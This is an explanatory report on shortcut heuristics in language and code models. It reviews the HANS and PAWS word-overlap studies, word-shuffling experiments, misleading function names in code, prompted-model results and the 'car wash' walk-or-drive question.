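# Shortcut heuristics in language and code models, and how they fail on structured inputs

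## What a shortcut is and when it fails

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a surface cue, works on most inputs like those in a model's training data, and fails when the cue no longer matches the correct answer. A surface cue is any feature a model can detect without working out structure, such as the words two sentences share, the name of a function, or a position in the text. Neural language and code models often use such rules to reach correct answers. The failures appear on structured inputs, where the correct answer depends on how the parts relate and not only on which parts occur. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its usual formulation in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and argued that many seemingly unrelated failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem.

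*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) includes the sentence pair "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge." If the first is true, so is the second. Swapping the nouns in the first sentence gives "The actor was paid by the judge," which still contains every word of the second sentence but no longer implies it. A rule that labels the second sentence as implied whenever the first contains all its words gets the original pair right and the altered pair wrong. Testing the rule on the original pair alone would not reveal that it ignores who paid whom.

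A short Python program can set the same trap:

```python
def compute_max(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result += v
    return result
```

This function correctly sums a list but has the wrong name. Given [3, 5, 2], it returns 10, while a reader who relied on the name would answer 5.

The sentence task is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, by making it true. Annotators judge this as ordinary readers would, not by formal logic, so some labels are arguable. After the nouns are swapped, for instance, the actor might also have paid the judge, so annotators can disagree over whether the premise contradicts the hypothesis or leaves it open, but in either case the premise does not entail the hypothesis. Lexical overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise,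 is 100% in both versions.

The program task is output prediction: stating what a program returns on a given input without running it, where the correct answer is not open to dispute. An identifier is a name in a program, such as that of a variable, function or class, and consistent renaming (also called alpha-renaming) replaces an identifier everywhere it refers to the same thing. For example, changing `compute_max` to `compute_sum` in the definition and in every call does not affect what the program does. The exceptions are mainly programs that look up their own names as text while they run, which Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) leave out of their study of how language models read renamed code. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing, but a purely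 syntactic check can decide whether they differ only by consistent renaming.

### Three conditions

A model learns from examples drawn from a training distribution, which is a particular mix of inputs and answers. Test items drawn from the same distribution cannot expose a shortcut, because the cue still works on them. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well but could only guess once the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Such a change between training and test is called a distribution shift. The two examples above are very small shifts, one in a pair of nouns and the other in a single name.

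A model takes a shortcut on a given test case when three things hold:

- The cue predicts the answer in the training data.
- The model's output depends on the cue.
- The correct answer does not depend on the cue in the test case.

Without the requirement about training data, any odd sensitivity would count as a shortcut. The requirement about the model's output separates a flaw in a dataset from a flaw in a model, because a dataset may contain a cue that a particular model never uses. Researchers can easily claim that a model's output depends on a cue when their evidence is weak. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, criticizes an earlier tool for comparing accuracy on inputs that happen to contain a cue with accuracy on inputs that don't. That comparison measures only a correlation, because the inputs may also differ in other ways. Showing dependence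 requires changing the cue and checking whether the output changes.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, set out nearly the same conditions for robots that follow spoken-style instructions. They write T for the instructed task and Z for an irrelevant visual cue such as the camera's viewpoint. In training the two are statistically dependent, I(T; Z) > 0, which means that knowing the viewpoint tells one something about the task. The test then crosses them: the robot gets task A with the viewpoint of task B, and the reverse. The design carries over to programs directly. With the list [3, 5, 2] as input, names and function bodies combine in four ways:

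| Function name | What the body does | Correct output | Output suggested by the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `compute_sum` | adds the values | 10 | 10 |
| `compute_max` | finds the largest value | 5 | 5 |
| `compute_max` | adds the values | 10 | 5 |
| `compute_sum` | finds the largest value | 5 | 10 |

In almost all ordinary code, the names match what the loop does, and on that code a model that reads only the names scores as well as one that follows the loop.

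Checking whether a cue predicted the answer in training is easier for fine-tuned models than for prompted ones. A fine-tuned model has had further training on examples of one task, and researchers can open that dataset and count how often the cue and the answer agree. A prompted model is a general language model that is given a description of the task in its input. Its training text is far too large for such a count, and often secret. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, one of the models that Shen and colleagues test, was trained on 6 trillion tokens, or word pieces, in its additional pre-training alone. For prompted models, the claim that a cue was predictive in training therefore usually rests on plausible assumptions, such as that programmers seldom call a summing function `compute_max`. An expectation that a model learns from such text is called a learned prior.

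The term "shortcut" has no agreed definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three existing definitions: a feature that fails under distribution shift, one whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes can break. Their own definition compares two features using pairs of inputs that agree in one feature and differ in the other, and identifies the pairs that the model wrongly judges to be in the same class or in different classes. They then prove that if some feature fully determines the correct answer and the model is right sometimes but not always, a shortcut feature relative to it must exist. Finding some shortcut in an imperfect model is therefore nearly uninformative, and the more interesting claims name the cue in advance.

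*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives another definition, which is too narrow for this report. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires the spurious part to carry information about the answer that the core part lacks, during training but not during deployment. This suits noisy prediction problems like the paper's own, which is to predict which optimisation algorithm will do best. But a program's code and input completely determine its output, so once these are known the function's name adds no information, in training or deployment. Under this definition, no model could take a shortcut on `compute_max`. The three conditions above require only that the cue be predictive by itself.

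### Useful evidence

Names and shared words are often good evidence, and people use them. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) had 88 Java developers look for defects in short pieces of code. The developers found semantic defects about 14% faster when the code used longer, descriptive names than when it used short ones. Descriptive names gave no such advantage for syntax errors, which developers can spot without understanding the code.

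Relying on names also leads people into mistakes when the names are bad. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from widely used Java libraries, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the methods, the original names brought no significant benefit, which the researchers attributed to poor and even misleading naming. The sample was small, but *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) reports that all the mistakes on those three methods came from developers who saw the original names. Since people rely on names too, models shouldn't be held to the standard of a reader who ignores them. Shen and colleagues describe the information in names as "often useful rather than spurious by default", and study what happens when it conflicts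 with the rest of the program.

A model can be said to take a shortcut only when the input contains enough information to determine the answer. If a snippet calls `sort_by_date` and the function is defined in another file, the name may be the best evidence available. A model that trusts the name is making a reasonable inference, even if the function turns out to do something else.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the distinction precise with two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, in an example that has both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name leaves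 the review as favourable as before. The word "not" is often necessary for a contradiction but is not sufficient for one.

Lexical overlap, like "not", can affect the correct answer. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but the entailment disappears if "teacher" replaces "actor" in the hypothesis. Most replacements that lower the overlap have this effect (synonyms are the exception), so even a perfect reader's answers will vary with overlap. The error is treating overlap as sufficient for entailment. The condition about the correct answer therefore has to apply to the individual test case. In the pair with the exchanged nouns, the hypothesis is not entailed to begin with, so the same replacement leaves the correct answer unchanged. "The teacher paid the judge" does not follow from "The actor was paid by the judge" either.

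Correlations alone don't show which features matter. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a good review, even though replacing it with another dish would not change the verdict. Conversely, if negated and plain sentences are equally common among good and bad reviews, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the verdict on its own, even though changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the subject matter. That knowledge is partial and open to dispute for English, but a programming language's definition supplies it for a complete program.

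### Ignorance and memorised items

A model might also get the exchanged nouns wrong because it never learned what the passive voice does. McCoy and colleagues tried to guard against this kind of problem when they built their sentence test, later called HANS. In one of their items, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer," but a model could hardly learn this if its training data never had a clause after "believed". They therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the training set in each relevant construction. Joshi and colleagues still have some doubts, because test writers who want to change the label while keeping the overlap high have to add something else, such as a passive or a word like "probably". Where that addition is rare in the training data, errors may come from its unfamiliarity rather than from the overlap.

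The two explanations do not exclude each other, since a model that cannot work out the structure has little except the cue to rely on. A test can, however, establish the direction of the errors. Suppose a function named `compute_max` actually returns the sum of a list. If a model predicts that it returns 9 on [3, 5, 2], that looks like a slip in addition. If the model predicts 5, but predicts 10 once the function has a truthful name, the misleading name is causing the error. This directional test measures whether errors move towards the answer that the misleading cue suggests, and not merely whether accuracy falls. Gerigk and colleagues apply it to robots, counting a failure as a shortcut only when the robot attempts the task that goes with the visual cue. The test is weaker when there are only two possible labels. On a pair without entailment, the only wrong answer is "entailment", so a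 model that gives this answer to everything can make the same errors as one that follows overlap. Pairs with little overlap are needed to distinguish the two.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from memorisation. A rule that only stores its training examples fails on new examples from the same distribution, whereas a shortcut succeeds on them and fails only after the distribution shifts. This distinction assumes that the test items are new. When a well-known function has appeared many times in a model's training text, the model may recall what the function returns, and renaming its variables can then lower accuracy simply by making the function harder to recognise. *Considerations and Pitfalls* warns of a similar problem in experiments on people, where programmers who recognise a piece of code expect it to do what it usually does, even after someone has modified it. Using newly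 written programs reduces the problem. Checking which wrong answer the model gives also helps, because failed recall gives no reason to expect the particular one that a misleading name suggests.

### The question for code

Models that read and write code misjudge what a function does when its name is misleading, use one variable where another belongs, or pass arguments in the wrong order. These may be the same kind of failure as the errors that shared words cause in NLI. Miceli-Barone and colleagues study errors on Python functions whose names have been swapped and attribute them to shortcut learning, which they describe as reliance on weak and mostly lexical correlations in the data. Shen and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel with NLI but limit their claims to the models, tasks and renamings they tested.

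The measures of Joshi and colleagues suggest that the parallel is weaker for function names than it first appears. In a complete program, a function's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for the output, so it is like "Spielberg" and unlike lexical overlap. Argument order is closer to the example of the judge and the actor. The calls `subtract(a, b)` and `subtract(b, a)` contain the same symbols but generally return different values, just as the two premises contain the same words but support different conclusions.

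Similar errors can have different causes, though. Suppose most copying functions in a model's training data take the source first and the destination second, but one library reverses the order. If the model still writes the source first for that library when the definition is in the prompt, it is following the usual order. If the definition is absent and the model writes each order about equally often, it is more likely that the model has not learned the library's order.

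## Sentence tests built so that shared words mislead

A model can lose points on an ordinary benchmark for many reasons, and its score does not show which. McCoy and colleagues designed the diagnostic test set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) so that a model using a specific shortcut must fail on a known part of it. In every HANS item, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, so lexical overlap is always 100% and cannot help a model decide.

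### Three heuristics

HANS targets three rules that a model might use for answering "entailment":

| Heuristic | The model answers "entailment" when | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | the premise contains every word of the hypothesis | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" → "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
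| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" → "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" → "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" → "The actor slept" |

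In the sentence about the senator, the words "the lawyer danced" are consecutive but don't form a grammatical unit, because "the lawyer" is the object of "near" and the subject of "danced" is the senator. In the sentence beginning with "if", "the actor slept" is a complete clause.

The three rules are nested, because every grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every unbroken run consists of words from the premise. A model that relies on lexical overlap will therefore answer "entailment" on every HANS item, whereas one that relies only on the constituent rule will make its mistakes on the constituent items. To distinguish these patterns, McCoy and colleagues excluded unbroken runs from the lexical overlap items and grammatical units from the subsequence items.

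The test sentences come from templates. One template, "The N1 P the N2 V", has slots for two nouns, a preposition and a verb. It produces sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not entail "The actor ran". Each heuristic gives the right answer on five templates and the wrong answer on five others. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 across all three heuristics.

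Templates also let the researchers control how much the words alone reveal about the answer. Reversing "The student read the book" gives "The book read the student", which a model could reject as absurd without looking at the premise. HANS avoids this by using nouns and verbs that remain plausible together when the subject and object are swapped. The minimum number of training examples for each verb, described earlier, was another control.

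NLI models usually choose among three labels, entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the premise neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into "non-entailment", which avoids the disagreement over reversed sentences mentioned earlier. McCoy and colleagues took each model's highest-scoring label and counted contradiction or neutral as non-entailment. Adding the scores for those two labels first made little difference, because the models almost always gave more than half of the probability to a single label. Merging the two labels before training also produced similar results.

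### Results for four models

All four models were trained on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs in which examples that fit the heuristics far outnumber those that contradict them. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences and has no information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence of words, and SPINN combines words according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. BERT learned from a large amount of unlabelled text before it was fine-tuned on MNLI.

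The table gives accuracy in percent, with the HANS scores in the order lexical overlap, subsequence, constituent.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, correct answer "entailment" | HANS, correct answer "non-entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Every model scored at least 93% where the heuristics give the right answer and at most 16% where they give the wrong one. The models were therefore not guessing, since a coin toss would give 50%, and picking one of the three original labels at random would produce non-entailment two times out of three. ESIM's six HANS scores average 50%, so a single average would have made its results look like guessing.

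The MNLI results rule out the possibility that the model answers "entailment" to everything. Such a model would get almost the same HANS scores, but it would get only about a third of MNLI items right, because the three labels are about equally common in MNLI.

However, BERT sometimes departed from the overlap rule. It scored 39% on items with conjunctions, where it had to recognize that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly rejected conclusions like "The doctor resigned" in 49% of cases, but conclusions like "The lawyer danced" in 0%.

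BERT did worse on subsequence items than on constituent items, even though the constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence items may have been harder, or that BERT may have learned a broad rule with exceptions for some constituent cases.

Ignorance of grammar is unlikely to explain BERT's score of zero on subject-object swaps. Yoav Goldberg had found that the same pre-trained model did well at subject-verb agreement, which requires distinguishing a verb's subject from its object. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably could make this distinction but had not learned from MNLI how it affects inference. Their retraining experiments, which a later section covers, support this conclusion.

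HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. The researchers recruited 200 crowd workers and discarded the answers of 105 who got at least one of ten simple control items wrong. The other 95 averaged 76%, compared with 92% for crowd workers on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. Some of the sentence types are known to mislead readers. In an earlier experiment, for example, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" believed that Jerry had played the violin.

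However, the crowd workers' mistakes did not follow the heuristics. The workers scored 75% where the answer was entailment and 77% where it was not, so general difficulty does not explain why the models' errors were all in one direction.

### One model trained a hundred times

The HANS results give one score per model and item type, but fine-tuning involves chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On MNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS items where the heuristics fail, they varied much more:

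| HANS items with the answer "non-entailment" | Lowest run (%) | Mean (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject-object swaps | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – prepositional phrases | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – relative clauses | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| – conjunctions | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| – passives | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Constituent, all | 3 | 13 | 24 |

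The 0% on subject-object swaps in the original HANS paper was thus at the bottom of a wide range. SPINN's lead over BERT on the subsequence items, 6% to 4%, is also less certain, because BERT's runs ranged from 1% to 14%. BERT's lead on the lexical overlap items is more secure, because even its worst run scored 5%, while the other three models scored 1% or 2%.

The passives are the most informative part of the table, because every run failed on them. Every run accepted at least 99% of the correct inferences, such as from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors". Every run also accepted at least 96% of the reversed ones, such as from the same sentence to "The authors supported the tourists". The overlap rule predicts both results. If BERT were simply misreading passives by taking the first noun as the person who acts, it would have rejected the correct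 inferences.

On ordinary MNLI text, all 100 runs also failed on the same 526 of the 9,815 development items, though some of those items have doubtful labels. In one of the 526, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. The swap follows the same pattern as the judge and actor example, but this sentence did not come from a template. The researchers count such items as further evidence for the overlap heuristic.

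Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of its errors on the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that many settings of the weights reach an equally low loss, so that chance decides which one a training run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that fits this explanation. They grouped the 100 models by the basin, or connected region of low loss, that each model's weights lay in. This gave essentially the same two groups as dividing the models by their success on the lexical overlap items.

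A shortcut is therefore a property of an individual trained model, and neither the architecture nor the training data determines whether a model will use it.

### Paraphrases that share their words

Shared words can mislead in the same way when a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe different journeys. Models for this task are often trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a set of about 400,000 question pairs labeled as duplicates or not. The two questions use exactly the same words in only about 1,000 of these pairs, and 80% of those are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to teach a model that word order matters.

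Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a dataset with many more such pairs from Quora and Wikipedia sentences. Their program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence, such as two places or two adjectives, and used a language model to select a natural-sounding result. Annotators corrected or rejected swapped sentences that were still awkward. Most swaps changed the meaning, so to get more pairs with the same meaning, the researchers translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which tends to change the order or a few words but keep the sense. Five people then judged whether the two sentences in each pair had the same meaning, and the researchers kept the 108,463 pairs on which at least four agreed.

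After training on QQP alone, BERT classified 90.5% of ordinary QQP pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs from Quora. For example, it labeled "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" as paraphrases. Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. All six models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 29.0% and 38.9%, as one would expect if high word overlap nearly always led them to answer "paraphrase".

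Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% and left its accuracy on QQP unchanged. A bag-of-words model, which here represents a sentence only by its words and pairs of adjacent words, improved from 29.0% to 30.0%. The gain thus depended on BERT's ability to represent sentence structure, which the simpler model lacked and which training on QQP alone had not led BERT to use.

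PAWS is closer to real language than HANS. Its sentences began as actual questions and encyclopedia text, and individual annotators agreed with the majority more than 90% of the time even before the researchers removed the disputed pairs. The swaps are still artificial, but models fail similarly on PAWS, which suggests that they did not fail on HANS merely because of strange sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran".

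### Shuffled sentences

HANS and PAWS change the word order but keep the sentences grammatical. Other researchers have scrambled the words completely and checked whether a model's answer stays the same. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 rearrangements of each premise-hypothesis pair, moving every word in both sentences from its original position. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, labelled 90.6% of the original MNLI pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one rearrangement.

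The second figure is less remarkable than it looks, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly hit the correct one at least once in 100 attempts. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models were not guessing, since they were usually confident in these answers, but other figures in their study are more informative. RoBERTa gave the correct label to 70.7% of the rearrangements of pairs it had originally labelled correctly. A pure bag-of-words model would have scored 100%, because it ignores word order, and a random guesser would have scored about 33%. RoBERTa was therefore largely but not completely insensitive to order. It was also more accurate when a rearrangement placed words among the parts of speech that usually surround them, which suggests that it partly reconstructed the sentence.

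Sinha and colleagues chose 200 sentence pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly after their words were shuffled, and asked two NLI experts to label them. The experts got 58% and 38% right. The comparison exaggerates RoBERTa's advantage because it includes only pairs the model got right.

A harder problem is that shuffled pairs have no established correct answer. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that entailment is technically undefined for sentences without a grammatical structure. A model might reasonably answer "neutral", or it might try to reconstruct the original sentence. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show a shortcut in the sense used here, which requires a correct answer that differs from the one the cue predicts.

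Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. The share of MNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled rearrangement fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, and accuracy on normal sentences did not drop. The model could evidently learn to recognise scrambled text, but recognising it is a different ability from using word order to work out who did what to whom.

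Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested models on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, after shuffling the words of only one sentence per example. They used only examples that the models had originally answered correctly, with equal numbers of both answers, so chance was 50%. On five tasks, including paraphrase, inference and sentiment, the models still labeled 76% to 89% of the shuffled examples correctly. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%.

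They also tried swapping just two nouns in a sentence, which usually leaves it grammatical. The models kept between 86% and 98% of their original answers on the same five tasks. For sentiment, that may often be correct, since swapping two nouns in a film review seldom turns praise into criticism. It is more troubling on QQP, where the models kept 86.9% of their answers and half of the examples were duplicates. Even if the models kept every answer of "not duplicate", they must still have labelled at least 74% of the altered duplicates as duplicates. Some of these swaps will have left the meaning intact, but others produced questions such as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

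### When word order is redundant

Giving the same answer after a sentence is scrambled need not be a mistake if the words reveal their original order. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, give the example "The cat is chasing two balls". Even when the words are scrambled, the cat must be doing the chasing, because "is" requires a singular subject and balls don't chase anything. Scrambling "The cat chased the mouse" hides which animal did the chasing, since a mouse could also chase a cat. Chen and colleagues propose that models ignore word order mainly where it is redundant, meaning that other features of the sentence supply the same information.

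They measure redundancy with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which expresses how much a scrambled sentence *t* reveals about the original sentence *s*:

PMI(s; t) = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the probability that a language model assigns to the original sentence, and q(s | t) is the probability that a second model assigns to it given the scrambled words. If only one arrangement makes sense, q(s | t) is close to 1. If two are equally plausible, q(s | t) is at most ½, and the PMI is at least one bit lower than with a single plausible arrangement.

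Chen and colleagues trained the language model T5 to restore the order of scrambled Wikipedia sentences. In tests, it restored 94.8% of sentences such as "Sam throws the rock", where the meanings of the words determine who acts. It restored 50.6% of sentences such as "Sam beats John", about what choosing between the two names at random would achieve.

Chen and colleagues then tested RoBERTa on seven tasks, using only examples it had answered correctly before scrambling. The higher the PMI, the more often RoBERTa gave the same answer after scrambling. The estimated effect across tasks was 1.87 on the scale of their statistical model, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67. They call this significant, but the interval just includes zero, so the average effect is less certain than its size suggests.

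Results also differed considerably between tasks. On RTE, an inference task, RoBERTa's consistency fell to nearly random when the PMI was low, so the model did depend on word order when the words alone could not replace it. On SST-2, a sentiment task, RoBERTa almost always kept its answer whatever the PMI, so redundant word order is unlikely to be the explanation. Words such as "thrilling" probably reveal the sentiment in any order, even when nobody could reconstruct the sentence.

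Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, also found that the effect of shuffling depends on the task. They examined RoBERTa models that other researchers had pre-trained on shuffled sentences. On GLUE, excluding the grammaticality task because its results were unstable, these models scored on average only 3.3 percentage points lower than a model pre-trained on normal text. On a group of more demanding tasks, the average gap was 8.1 points. One of those tasks has sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where a model has to identify who did the explaining to work out who "he" is.

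Shuffling the training text had not removed all information about word order either. The earlier researchers had moved whole words, but RoBERTa processes words in smaller pieces, and the pieces of each word had stayed in sequence. A simple classifier using the shuffled model's internal representations correctly identified which of two words came first in a normal sentence about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for a model with no information about position.

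Redundancy cannot explain the failures on HANS, though it may explain much of the insensitivity to word order in the shuffling studies. The nouns and verbs in HANS combine plausibly either way round, so in its subject-object swaps, as with "Sam beats John", only the order shows who did what. BERT averaged 19% accuracy on those items across 100 runs. The word swaps in PAWS pose the same problem whenever both versions make sense.

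These failures are consistent with the overlap heuristic, but narrower rules, such as one for passives and another for swapped nouns, could produce many of the same answers. HANS alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its thirty templates cover only a small and rather odd part of English. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested date from 2016 to 2018 and learned the task from a single labelled dataset, MNLI. Much newer models can attempt NLI from a prompt without that training, so the cues in MNLI may not affect them in the same way.

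## Surface cues in prompted language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight general language models from 2023 on six possible shortcuts. Three were the HANS heuristics. To test the other three, they altered MNLI pairs by adding a true but irrelevant negation, adding repetitive filler at different positions, or rewriting the premise in Biblical style. They prompted the models either to answer directly or to reason step by step first, each with and without solved MNLI examples.

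The table gives some of their accuracies in percent. Each HANS cell gives accuracy first on the items where "entailment" is correct, then on the items where it is wrong.

| Model and prompt | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 86 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81 | 94 / 100 | 98 / 61 | 96 / 94 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, direct | 54 | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |
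| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, step by step | 56 | 60 / 75 | 53 / 57 | 54 / 42 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, direct | 58 | 67 / 41 | 62 / 54 | 78 / 35 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 58 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 3 | 100 / 2 |

GPT-4 did not follow the lexical overlap rule. It rejected all the misleading overlap items, whereas BERT rejected an average of 28% of them across its hundred runs. GPT-4 still accepted about a quarter of the misleading subsequence items. LLaMA2-Chat-13B made errors much like BERT's on the subsequence and constituent items.

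With three solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS item. It scored 58% on MNLI, so it was not giving that answer to every input. ChatGLM3-6B had similar HANS results with examples but scored 36% on MNLI, close to chance, so it may have given the same answer to everything regardless of word overlap.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more, unless the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The LLaMA2 results support this when the prompt contains examples. Accuracy on misleading constituent items fell from 33% for the 7B model to 12% for the 13B and 2% for the 70B. But without examples, the 70B model did at least as well as the 7B on all three kinds of misleading item.

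They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the effect depends on the model. LLaMA2-Chat-13B improved from 1% to 42% on misleading constituent items but fell from 96% to 54% on the others, so its average stayed at 48%. It answered "entailment" less often but became no better at telling misleading items from the others, which suggests that it could not analyse the sentences. Mistral-7B did get better at telling them apart, and its average on subsequence items rose from 66% to 74%. GPT-4 improved on constituent items and got worse on subsequence items.

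Appending "and green is not red" to a hypothesis doesn't change whether the premise entails it, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. It also answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it used negation as a cue for that label. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy only to 58%. Accuracy also fell to 67% with the repetitive filler and 70% with the Biblical style, but these results are weaker evidence of shortcuts because neither change suggests a particular wrong answer.

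### Newer inference results

A search of papers since June 2025 found no HANS scores for prompted models released in 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. Recent papers still test fine-tuned models on HANS. In *UNMASK*, for instance, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored about 10% on items with misleading word overlap.

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) provides some indirect evidence that prompted models rely on surface cues. The study gave inference pairs containing metaphors to seven prompted models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, and found that lexical overlap and sentence length affected accuracy more than metaphors did. Many of the hypotheses repeat the premise with only the metaphor replaced. When another language model rewrote the metaphorical sentences in literal language, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 92%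 to 86%, even though literal sentences should be easier to understand. The drop is consistent with a reliance on shared words, but the rewriting may also have changed the meaning of some sentences, whose labels were not updated.

### The car wash problem

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if a car wash is 50 metres away, should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive? The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be at the car wash. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

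Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated this in seven open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves. They calculated a score from the probabilities of the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. The distances tested ranged from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. If the need for the car determined the model's answer, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance.

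Each model's car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as its coffee-shop scores, but were lower by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 units across models. Six models switched to "drive" only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but only because its scores favoured walking so weakly to begin with. It scored just 0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make the score negative.

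The need for the car therefore affected every model's answer, but in six models it did not outweigh a short distance. These six seem more likely to have given the relevant information little weight than to have ignored it.

Li and colleagues also replaced either the distance or the goal in the question to see which mattered more. Replacing the distance with contradictory text changed the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as doing the same to the goal. With neutral replacement text, the ratio was 1.2 to 19, so they treat this result as qualitative.

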